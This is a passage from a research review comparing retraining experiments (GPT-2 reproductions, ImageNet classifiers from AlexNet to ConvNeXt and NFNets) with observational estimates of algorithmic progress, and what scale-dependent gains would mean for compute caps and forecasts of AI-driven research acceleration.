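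Results on other tests are less favorable. The reproduction in *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (suzyahyah, 2025) matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag but not on LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage. The model in *gpt2-124m-ckpt* (zzkai098), trained for about $27 on four passes over 10 billion tokens, matched GPT-2 on multiple-choice tests but not on encyclopedia text. The model in *gpt2-124m-fineweb* cost about $6 and had a lower loss than GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu, but it also did worse on LAMBADA.

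| Reproduction | Where it matched or beat GPT-2 | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| suzyahyah | HellaSwag | LAMBADA and WikiText |
| zzkai098 | Five multiple-choice tests overall | WikiText perplexity, 34.4 against 25.4 |
| *gpt2-124m-fineweb* | FineWeb-Edu loss, 3.08 against 3.29 | LAMBADA accuracy, 23% against 33% |
| Thomas | FineWeb loss, 3.42 against 3.50 | Following instructions, 18 against 26 out of 100 |

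The $6 model's multiplier is well above 1 when measured by loss on FineWeb-Edu, but it is undefined on LAMBADA because the new model has not yet reached the old one's accuracy. Different training text is an obvious explanation but may not be the only one, since the first reproduction in the table used OpenWebText, which imitates GPT-2's own data, and still fell short.

Thomas has studied his model's weakness in the most detail. He trained models with GPT-2's basic design on 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb and compared them with OpenAI's released weights. To test instruction-following, he trained each model on example questions and answers until its loss on held-out examples began to rise. This took two passes through the examples for OpenAI's smallest model and between four and seven for his own. He then had GPT 5.5 grade each model's answers to new questions. OpenAI's smallest model gave better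 answers than any of his, including those with a lower loss on FineWeb.

The loss comparison favored Thomas's models in two ways. They had trained on text from the same source as the test data, and they had 163 million parameters because they used separate token tables for input and output. GPT-2 uses one table for both and has 124 million.

Thomas later found that his test program, which was supposed to restore each model to its best state before testing it, had never saved a copy of that state. Fixing this bug changed the order of his own models but left OpenAI's in front. The size of the gap is less certain. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* (Thomas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's original model scored 16.7 and Thomas's best model 16.5 in an earlier round of tests. In the more recent rounds, the gap was at least five points, while he regards differences of one or two points as noise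 from the AI grader.

GPT-2's longer training might explain its advantage, so Thomas doubled one model's training, once with 6.4 billion different tokens and once with two passes over the original 3.2 billion. The losses on FineWeb were 3.325 and 3.326, much lower than the 3.419 of the model with half the training. But instruction-following scores rose by only about one point, which could be noise. Longer training could still explain GPT-2's advantage, since 6.4 billion tokens is less than 2% of what GPT-2 would have processed in 42 passes.

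A full test would be affordable, since training GPT-2's smallest version on OpenWebText for 42 passes would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly as much as Karpathy's $672 run. Testing copies of the model saved after 1, 4, 10, 20 and 42 passes would show whether more passes improve instruction-following or LAMBADA scores after the loss on other web text has stopped falling. The test could also show which estimates of the number of passes fit the released model, though it would not recover the original training data.

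The number of passes over the data also affects which old settings are sensible. Liu, Bauer and Manning note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that developers of large language models have stopped using dropout because a single pass causes little overfitting. Reproducing GPT-2 with one pass but keeping its dropout would therefore handicap the old model, while repeating the data many times without dropout could let it memorize the text. The published description of GPT-2 leaves other gaps, and Karpathy filled some of them with settings from the GPT-3 paper for his video *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* (2024).

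Dropout during pretraining does not seem to explain Thomas's result. His one comparable model with dropout scored 17 on instruction-following, while the same design without it scored 21. But he had usually kept the same dropout setting for the later training on questions and answers, so the comparison changed dropout in both stages. In late August 2026, when the original weights were still ahead, Thomas began testing the effect of dropout in the later stage separately.

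## Retraining older image classifiers

Researchers retrained old image classifiers before they tried the method on language models. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023 and uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which a network's first guess is right. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right category is among the network's five best guesses.

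The older designs are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and apply the same weights at every position. Since 2020, the main alternative has been the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them like tokens in a text. ImageNet is small enough that developers train on it for many passes, called epochs, so a good recipe has to keep the network from memorizing the photographs.

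### Matching AlexNet with less compute

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of about fifteen classifiers and recorded when each one matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image, the images per epoch and the epochs needed. The number of images per epoch is the same for every network, so it cancels out when two networks are compared. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-B0 took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. AlexNet therefore used (90 × 0.77)/(4 × 0.39), or about 44, times as much compute as EfficientNet-B0.

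| Network | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per image | Multiplier over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 (2014) | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach this target, although its final accuracy was higher. Large networks are bigger than they need to be for such an easy target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50, the compute it needed to reach the target fell by a factor of 2.1.

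They did very little tuning. Nearly all the networks used PyTorch's suggested settings, with a lower starting learning rate for designs that predate batch normalization. As a check, they tried three learning rates and three amounts of decay on one small ResNet, and the suggested settings did best.

One change that did matter was to the learning rate schedule. PyTorch's schedule cut the rate tenfold every 30 epochs, and many of the newer networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 but hardly changed final accuracy. The 44-fold figure therefore includes some progress in scheduling as well as in architecture. The EfficientNet result also came from that network's developers, who ran it with a shortened warmup, and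 it excludes the compute used in the automated search that produced the design.

EfficientNet needed 10 times less compute than ResNet-50 to reach a harder target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. At the easier target in the table, EfficientNet needed about 20 times less compute than ResNet-50, but only about 9 times less than the shrunken ResNet. The multiplier is therefore nearly the same at the two targets when both designs are a sensible size for the task. Two points are weak evidence, but they show no sign of the growth with scale that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers over LSTMs.

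### The 1989 digit recognizer

In a 2022 blog post, Karpathy rebuilt a much older network, which LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original training run took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's took 90 seconds on a laptop. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapted the post into teaching exercises.

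Andrej Karpathy could not copy the 1989 digit-recognition network exactly. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later collection. The 1989 paper also left out how some layers connect and was unclear about the starting weights. His version misclassified 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% for the original, and the different images may explain the improvement.

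He then added later techniques one after another, without making the network larger:

| Cumulative change | Epochs | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 23 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, with simpler activation functions | 80 | 32 |

The new loss function eliminated errors on the training digits without reducing errors on the test digits, which shows that the network was memorizing the training set. Most of the later improvement came from shifting the images and from dropout, which both make memorization harder. Together, the changes cut the number of errors by about 60%, but training took about 3.5 times as many steps. The experiment therefore shows how much more accurate the old network could have been, but it doesn't show that the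 network could have been trained with less compute.

Karpathy also trained on 50,000 digits for 100 epochs. The unmodified network then made 54 errors, and the version with all the later techniques made 24. The extra data removed 28 errors under the old recipe but only 8 under the new one, which already made better use of each image. A difference of 8 errors could also be partly chance. Training on the larger dataset took much more compute, since the unmodified network processed about 30 times as many images as in the reproduction. A tiny vision transformer with a similar number of parameters and operations did worse than the convolutional network.

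### New recipes for ResNets

The residual network, or ResNet, introduced in 2015, became the standard baseline for new image classifiers. Researchers often trained a new architecture with the latest methods and compared its accuracy with a ResNet-50 accuracy from years earlier.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept the ResNet-50 architecture unchanged and searched for a better training recipe. PyTorch's standard version had a top-1 accuracy of 76.1% after 90 epochs. Their best recipe reached 80.4% after 600 epochs, which took 110 hours on four V100 GPUs. This recipe used a different optimizer and loss function, blended pairs of training images, distorted images at random, and sometimes skipped whole layers during training.

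Longer training was not the only reason for the gain. A lower-compute recipe ran for 100 epochs on images of 160 × 160 pixels instead of 224 × 224. A convolutional network's arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so this run took a little over half as much compute as the standard one, yet it reached 78.1%, two points higher. A small part of that difference may come from testing on a slightly larger portion of each photograph.

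Training longer under an old recipe can reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) extended the training of a 200-layer ResNet from 90 to 350 epochs, and the model overfitted and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.8%. Longer training helped only after they added regularization (methods that discourage memorization). If more epochs do not help the old recipe, the compute multiplier may be undefined, which is one reason most vision studies report accuracies instead.

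The training changes also interacted. Adding dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, but when Bello and colleagues then reduced the weight decay, accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Together, the training changes raised the network's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%.

A training recipe that works well for one network can work less well for another. Wightman and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning a separate 300-epoch recipe for DeiT-S, a vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50. ResNet-50 outscored DeiT-S by 79.9% to 79.6% with the ResNet recipe, but DeiT-S outscored ResNet-50 by 80.4% to 79.2% with the transformer recipe. Across 100 runs of ResNet-50 with different random seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. When each network uses its better recipe, DeiT-S leads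 by 0.5 points.

### Separating training from architecture

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, tested which features behind transformers' success would also work in a convolutional network. They first trained ResNet-50 with a transformer-style recipe for 300 epochs, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then kept the recipe fixed and, without adding attention, changed the architecture step by step to resemble Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image.

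One of the largest gains, from 79.5% to 80.5% accuracy, came from applying each filter to a single input channel (depthwise convolution) and widening the network to compensate. Removing most of the activation functions added another 0.7 points. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization helped slightly, although earlier work had found that the same change hurts an original ResNet. The finished network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a Swin model that uses the same number of operations per image. At a larger size, ConvNeXt reached 83.6% and Swin 83.5%.

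The last column gives training's share of the total gain in accuracy.

| Starting network | Old recipe | New recipe | New recipe and architecture | Share from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, Bello and colleagues | 79.0% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 73% |
| ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues | 76.1% | 78.8% | 82.0% | 46% |
| ResNet-200, Liu and colleagues | 78.2% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 54% |

These shares depend on how good the new recipe is. Wightman and colleagues' 300-epoch recipe raised the same ResNet-50 to 79.8% accuracy, a point higher than Liu and colleagues' recipe did. Using it as the intermediate step would raise training's share for ResNet-50 from 46% to about 63%. ConvNeXt might also improve with a recipe tuned for it, which would raise architecture's share. Training probably accounted for about half of the improvement or more.

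Retraining alone closed most of the gap to the transformers of the time. ResNet-50 trailed the small Swin model by 5.2 points with its old recipe, by 1.5 points after 300 epochs with the better recipe, and by 0.9 points after 600.

### Convolutional networks at large budgets

The case for vision transformers had always been strongest for large-scale training. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced them, compared them with ResNets after training both on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of about 300 million images. The transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as the ResNets to reach the same average performance on five other datasets.

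In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) objected that many comparisons with vision transformers used weak convolutional baselines, typically the original ResNet. They trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labeled images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They kept the published architecture and most of the recipe but tuned the learning rate separately for each training length. Loss on held-out images fell as a power law over budgets from 400 to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU v4 processors.

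For comparison, they took the published accuracies of the best vision transformers and estimated how long those models would take to train on the same processors.

| Network | Type | TPU v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

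The match is close, but small differences in accuracy can correspond to sizable differences in compute. The more accurate of the two ViT models scored a quarter of a point higher and used about 2.3 times as many core hours. At that rate, an error of 0.1 points in either network's accuracy would change the compute multiplier by about 40%. A several-fold advantage for transformers is therefore very unlikely, but either design could still have a small advantage.

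Core hours also depend on the hardware. The NFNet code was optimized for TPU v4. On the older TPU v3, the network would apparently need about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints "250"), more than the 210,000 reported for ViT-g/14. The transformers had also trained on a slightly smaller image dataset.

Combining convolution and attention may work better than using either alone. In *CoAtNet* (2021), a network that combined them almost matched an earlier NFNet's 89.2% accuracy with half the training time, and reached 89.8% with a similar amount of training.

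*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes ResNets and vision transformers as similarly accurate once the ResNets are trained with modern methods. Vision transformers have also gained much from better training recipes. The first ones needed enormous datasets to compete, and *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) credits image mixing, stronger augmentation and regularization with greatly reducing that need.

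The latest retraining experiments support the warnings about recipes. When Vysyaraju and colleagues tuned baselines for their layerwise learning rates, they had to use AdamW for ConvNeXt because SGD did not get close enough to its best known result. The benefit of adjusting learning rates also shrank as training got longer. For two of the three architectures they trained for 100 epochs, the layerwise recipes performed practically the same as a tuned baseline. Faster early learning in a short test can therefore look like a lasting improvement.

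### Why the LSTM stayed behind

The LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained also had a modern optimizer and learning-rate schedule, yet it needed 7.9 to 29 times as much compute as a transformer. Convolutional networks started with a smaller gap, which even the original vision transformer paper put at 2 to 4 times. Hernandez and Brown also found a large gap in language, estimating from published compute figures that the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 LSTM translation system.

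Repeated data explains part of the contrast. In a 600-epoch run, the network trains on each ImageNet photograph 600 times, and much of a modern vision recipe is meant to make that repetition useful. An old network trained without those methods has much more to gain from them than the LSTM, which was trained on plentiful web text. Limited data can also hide differences between architectures. Bello and colleagues found that error fell as a power law with the operations per image for smaller ResNets but leveled off for larger ones. If limited data caused the leveling off, a better architecture can add little.

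This explanation fits the ImageNet experiments better than the NFNet results. The NFNets made at most eight passes over 4 billion images, and their loss was still falling steadily at the largest budgets.

Convolutional networks were also tuned more thoroughly than LSTMs. Wightman and colleagues searched over optimizers, loss functions and regularization methods for a single architecture, while the MIT study tuned only the LSTM's learning rate, in runs one-fortieth as long as the full runs. In their NFNet experiments, Smith and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as training got longer, and fell faster for large networks. If LSTMs behave the same way, the largest ones in the MIT study had the least suitable learning rates, which would make the LSTM's scaling line too flat.

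Measuring the vision gap in accuracy makes it look smaller than it is. Doubling ResNet-50's training from 300 to 600 epochs, with slightly different regularization, added only about 0.6 points of accuracy. DeiT-S's half-point lead is therefore equivalent to nearly a factor of 2 in compute, although most readers of an accuracy table would call the two networks equal. Loss and accuracy can also rank models differently. The NFNets with the lowest loss on the large image collection were not always the most accurate on ImageNet after further training. Even so, a factor of 2 is far below the LSTM's 7.9 to 29.

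The choice of old network probably matters more. A 2015 ResNet already had many layers, residual connections and normalization, while the MIT study's LSTM had one layer and no residual connections or normalization. AlexNet also lacks residual connections and batch normalization, so it is a closer counterpart to the LSTM, and its 44-fold gap to EfficientNet is comparable to the LSTM's gap. ConvNeXt and the NFNets are more like the redesigned recurrent networks, which have kept up with transformers in large runs.

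AlexNet might still have closed much of the 44-fold gap if trained with the recipes that helped ResNets, since Hernandez and Brown kept its original schedule and added none of the later augmentation methods. AlexNet's 90-epoch run took well under 10^18 FLOP, so a researcher could test this by running hundreds of trials with different recipes and measuring how much of the gap remained.

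## How retraining results compare with estimates from published models

Most estimates of how quickly language models are becoming more efficient are based on published models rather than retraining. These estimates tend to be higher than those from retraining, but the two kinds of study often measure different things. In the table, the annual gain is the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year.

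| Estimate | Period | Training compute (FLOP) | Yardstick | Reference | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, published models | 2012–2023 | Many budgets, over eight orders of magnitude | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | Trend across all models | 2.83 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised extrapolation | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | Loss on C4 | One-layer LSTM | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, first version at fixed compute | 2012–2023 | 10^18 | Loss on C4 | One-layer LSTM | 1.58 |
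| Patel and Han, data and models together | 2019–2025 | Up to 10^19 | Ten OLMES tests | GPT-2's recipe on OpenWebText | 1.57 |
| Gundlach, GPT-2 speedrun records | 2019–2026 | Under 10^19 | Loss of 3.28 on FineWeb | Reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 | about 1.6 |

The three annual gains near 1.6 match largely by coincidence. The 1.58 comes from a 155-fold total, almost all from replacing LSTMs with transformers on unchanged data. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and most of their gain came from data. The speedrun contest keeps the data fixed and began only in May 2024, but Gundlach spread the contest's roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2's release. Over the contest's 22 months, the same gain would be more than 6-fold a year.

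The annual rate implied by the 155-fold gain also depends on the dates used. Gundlach spread the gain over 2012 to 2023, but Forethought assigns it to 2017 to 2025, which gives about 1.9-fold a year. The new fits in the revised MIT study give a similar total, about 160-fold, if the transformer has the budget of 10^18 FLOP. If the LSTM has that budget, they give only about 60-fold, or 1.45-fold a year over 2012 to 2023.

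Leaving out the LSTM makes the comparison fairer. Gundlach calculates that the methods in the MIT study improved efficiency 2.85-fold between 2019 and 2023 at about 10^18 FLOP, or 1.3-fold a year. Patel and Han's gain from models alone was 1.24-fold a year. The two rates are similar, but this is weak evidence because most of the 2.85-fold gain comes from a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, which the MIT researchers took from other papers.

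### Estimating progress without retraining

The simplest observational method is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute successive models needed to reach it. With few models, the result can be absurd. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that, compounded over a year, this implies 5^12-fold progress, or about 240-million-fold.

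Estimates also depend on the chosen performance level, with harder targets making new methods look more important. In computer vision, this choice can change the estimated pace of progress by around a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

Ho and colleagues instead fitted one scaling law to all their models, with a term for publication date:

L = B·(N·e^(g_N·t))^(−α) + G·(D·e^(g_D·t))^(−β)

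Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods increase a model's effective size and effective data. Compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g_N + g_D) each year. The researchers collected more than 400 models, but only about 231 had all the necessary information, and they used at most three from each paper. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit.

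"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred model, that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to annual gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, which compound over eleven years to about 600-fold at the low end and several hundred million-fold at the high end. The MIT total of 3,360-fold is within this range, but so are many very different totals.

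Gundlach and colleagues report a remaining gap of 6.5-fold between their total and the 22,000-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues. But that estimate covers only nine years, while the Gundlach total covers eleven. Extending the estimate to eleven years at 2.83-fold a year would raise it to about 93,000-fold and widen the gap to 28-fold.

The two studies also differ on how much of the total gain came from transformers. In Ho and colleagues' fit, switching to transformers was worth only 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP, with an interval of 3.2 to 28. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives 352-fold at a similar budget, even when the transformer's compute is allocated poorly. Ho and colleagues used the same scaling exponents for transformers and other models, so growth in the transformer's advantage with compute may have been counted as progress over time. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM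 algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this kind. When Ho and colleagues excluded transformers, they estimated a halving time of 8.8 months, but so few models remained that the interval included no progress.

### Differences between developers

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result because developers choose their budgets partly according to how good their methods are. In a simplified version with only data and time,

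ln L = constant − β·ln D − b·t − β·ε

where b is the effect of each passing year and ε is the part of a developer's quality that the researcher cannot observe. The estimated rate of progress is b/β. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit credits some of their skill to data. The estimate of β is then too high and the rate of progress too low. If better methods let a developer compete with less data, the bias runs the other way. Whitfill finds both cases plausible.

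Whitfill simulated the problem using the dates and dataset sizes of Ho and colleagues' models and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend heavily on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill estimated the bias in the real data by comparing the exponent β from controlled experiments, around 0.37, with the value from Ho and colleagues' fit, about 0.04. Dividing by an exponent nine times too small would overstate the growth rate about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

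Retraining results make a ninefold error look unlikely. Correcting for it would reduce the estimate of 2.83-fold a year to about 1.12-fold, and the 22,000-fold total to about 3-fold. A 3-fold total is less than the smaller of the gaps the MIT study measured between LSTMs and transformers. Part of the difference in β also arises because most of Ho and colleagues' fits leave out the irreducible loss. This shrinks β and b by the same proportion, so b/β hardly changes. Ho and colleagues found that including the irreducible loss made little difference to their halving times.

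A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), partly avoided the selection problem. It combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then measured the effect of compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each generation share a recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Better methods added about 0.297 units a year at fixed compute, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

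This estimate is very sensitive to the slope. One Llama generation implied a gain of 4-fold a year and another implied 20-fold, and the full range was 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers also assumed that the gain was the same at every scale because they had too little data to test for differences.

### A best guess of tenfold a year

Anson Ho, lead author on both studies, has since described their weaknesses in an essay for Epoch AI. Ho calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating and notes that published estimates, including their error ranges, run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers can also tune models for benchmarks in ways that don't help with real tasks, which would exaggerate progress, though Ho expects this effect to be modest.

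Ho's best guess is nevertheless about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length. Ho expects a high rate because different observational methods all allow for gains of several-fold a year, and leaders of AI companies have described similar rates. Ho also cites individual models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. Ho estimates that models like these improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

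The observational studies share many weaknesses, including scarce data on training compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments would be. Ho also doubts that algorithms alone could produce a 10-fold gain each year. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a roughly million-fold gain, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that better data and gains that grow with compute explain much of the measured progress.

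### What could explain the differences

Compute level could account for the largest factor in the gap between retraining results and published estimates. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an increase of nearly 170-fold. From 10^18 FLOP to the larger budget, the gain grows about 20-fold. These factors depend on extrapolating the LSTM's scaling line far beyond the experiments. Patel and Han also list scale as one reason their result is lower than Ho and colleagues' 3-fold a year, since some newer components help mainly in large models or on long passages.

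Data could account for a factor of 3 to 12. Ho and colleagues cannot separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text, while the MIT researchers kept the text fixed. Gundlach and colleagues allow for a gain of about 3-fold from better datasets. They cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the team that ran it reported a 10-fold gain for its own new dataset.

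Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain on test questions, which may not carry over to loss on the Wikipedia and newspaper text that Ho and colleagues used. Some cheap GPT-2 reproductions, for example, did worse than the original on encyclopedia text. *nanochat* reached GPT-2's benchmark score for about a six-hundredth of the original cost. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software optimization and 8-fold from data. These factors are a plausibility check, not measurements. Similarly, Byrnes would expect data to matter less if the models were compared on loss.

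Tokenizers are the easiest to quantify of the innovations missing from the MIT total. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which inefficient tokenization raised training costs by 68%, and they allow a factor of about 1.6 for tokenization. Byrnes thinks this overstates historical progress, because the 68% seems to come from using a tokenizer built on English text for many languages. Methods for handling long passages without running out of memory were probably also important, but Byrnes could not find a good estimate of their value.

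A 3-fold gain from data and a 1.6-fold gain from tokenizers would together explain most of the 6.5-fold gap, but this agreement may be accidental, since the gap grows to 28-fold when both totals cover eleven years. Byrnes was puzzled that the first version of the MIT study came so close to Ho and colleagues' total, given how much it had left out. The revised total is lower, so the omitted innovations could have contributed more, but the total is too uncertain to show how much they did.

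Post-training could explain much of the difference between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. In Epoch AI's summary, individual post-training methods usually give gains of 5-fold to 30-fold, and early reasoning models gained roughly 10-fold on science and mathematics tests. A 10-fold gain multiplies the annual rate by 10 if it arrives in one year, but by only about 1.5 if it is spread over six. These figures leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer each question.

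Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, can inflate the apparent gain further. DistilBERT learned from the language model BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The saving is more than 30-fold if researchers count only DistilBERT's training, but there is no saving if they also count BERT's.

Differences in tuning can make retraining estimates lower or higher than those from published models. Observational studies take old models as their developers trained them, so better tuning counts as progress. Retraining studies often give the old design modern settings, which removes some of that progress (about eightfold in the MIT study's dropout test). Poor tuning of the retrained LSTM would instead make progress look larger. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction gives an annual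 gain of 1.75-fold to 2.6-fold, so tuning errors could explain much of the gap with Ho and colleagues' estimate or widen it.

### If most gains depend on scale

Forethought and Epoch AI have discussed what scale-dependent progress would mean for policy and forecasts. They quote the first version of the MIT study, which estimated total gains above 20,000-fold at 2025 budgets, but most of their arguments depend on gains growing with compute rather than on the exact figures.

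The source of measured progress matters for limits on training compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. After five years at that rate, developers could do with 10^24 FLOP what now takes about 2.4 × 10^26, so the proposal would also restrict research on better methods. But if much of the measured progress came from using ever more compute, a cap would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research.

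The cap would still weaken over time. Patel and Han found a gain of 1.57-fold a year with budgets of at most 10^19 FLOP, in a period with no architectural change as large as the switch to transformers. Over five years, that compounds to about 9.5-fold, and post-training could add more. But data gains might be smaller near the cap. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, reports that filtering helps less as compute grows, until using all the data works best.

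The opposite policy, letting training runs grow while slowing research, looks less promising if gains depend on scale, because larger budgets make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. Forethought considers a plan in which the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so researchers would probably notice it soon.

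Large developers would also benefit most from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues' 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP is smaller than the 32-fold improvement in hardware performance that Moore's law would give in a decade, at one doubling every two years. Smaller developers can still gain indirectly by distilling large models. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen so quickly.

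Compute could limit the discovery of methods as well as their value. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm might perform worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones, so a laboratory with little compute would reject it. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives layer normalization as an example of a method that is easy to find at small scale, since it already sped up the much smaller networks of 2016. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that looked good in small models but not in large ones.

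These limits matter for the possibility of a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems do AI research and, without more training compute, produce better systems that do still more. Forecasters often describe this with a number r, where doubling all past research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

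Many of those estimates assume that efficiency improves 3-fold a year. If research effort grew at the same rate, replacing 3-fold with Ho's 10-fold would roughly double r, since ln 10 is about 2.1 times ln 3. Replacing 3-fold with the 1.58-fold gain at fixed compute would cut r by more than half. Ho concludes that an acceleration is less likely than it had seemed, because the usual calculations attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs. Ho still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year.

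Forethought argues that scale-dependence could also make an acceleration more likely. If new methods become useful only above certain compute budgets, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found. AI researchers working with runs of 10^32 FLOP might find methods that nobody could have recognized at 10^27. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may be an example, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought expects this method to depend on scale but finds no conclusive evidence.

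The compute limit may also matter less for progress that comes from data. Patel and Han report a suggestion by AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could improve training data simply by testing many alternatives. Tests on small models take little compute, but the best data for a small model may not be the best for a large one. A limited supply of new data could also slow this progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages would delay an acceleration but probably not stop it.
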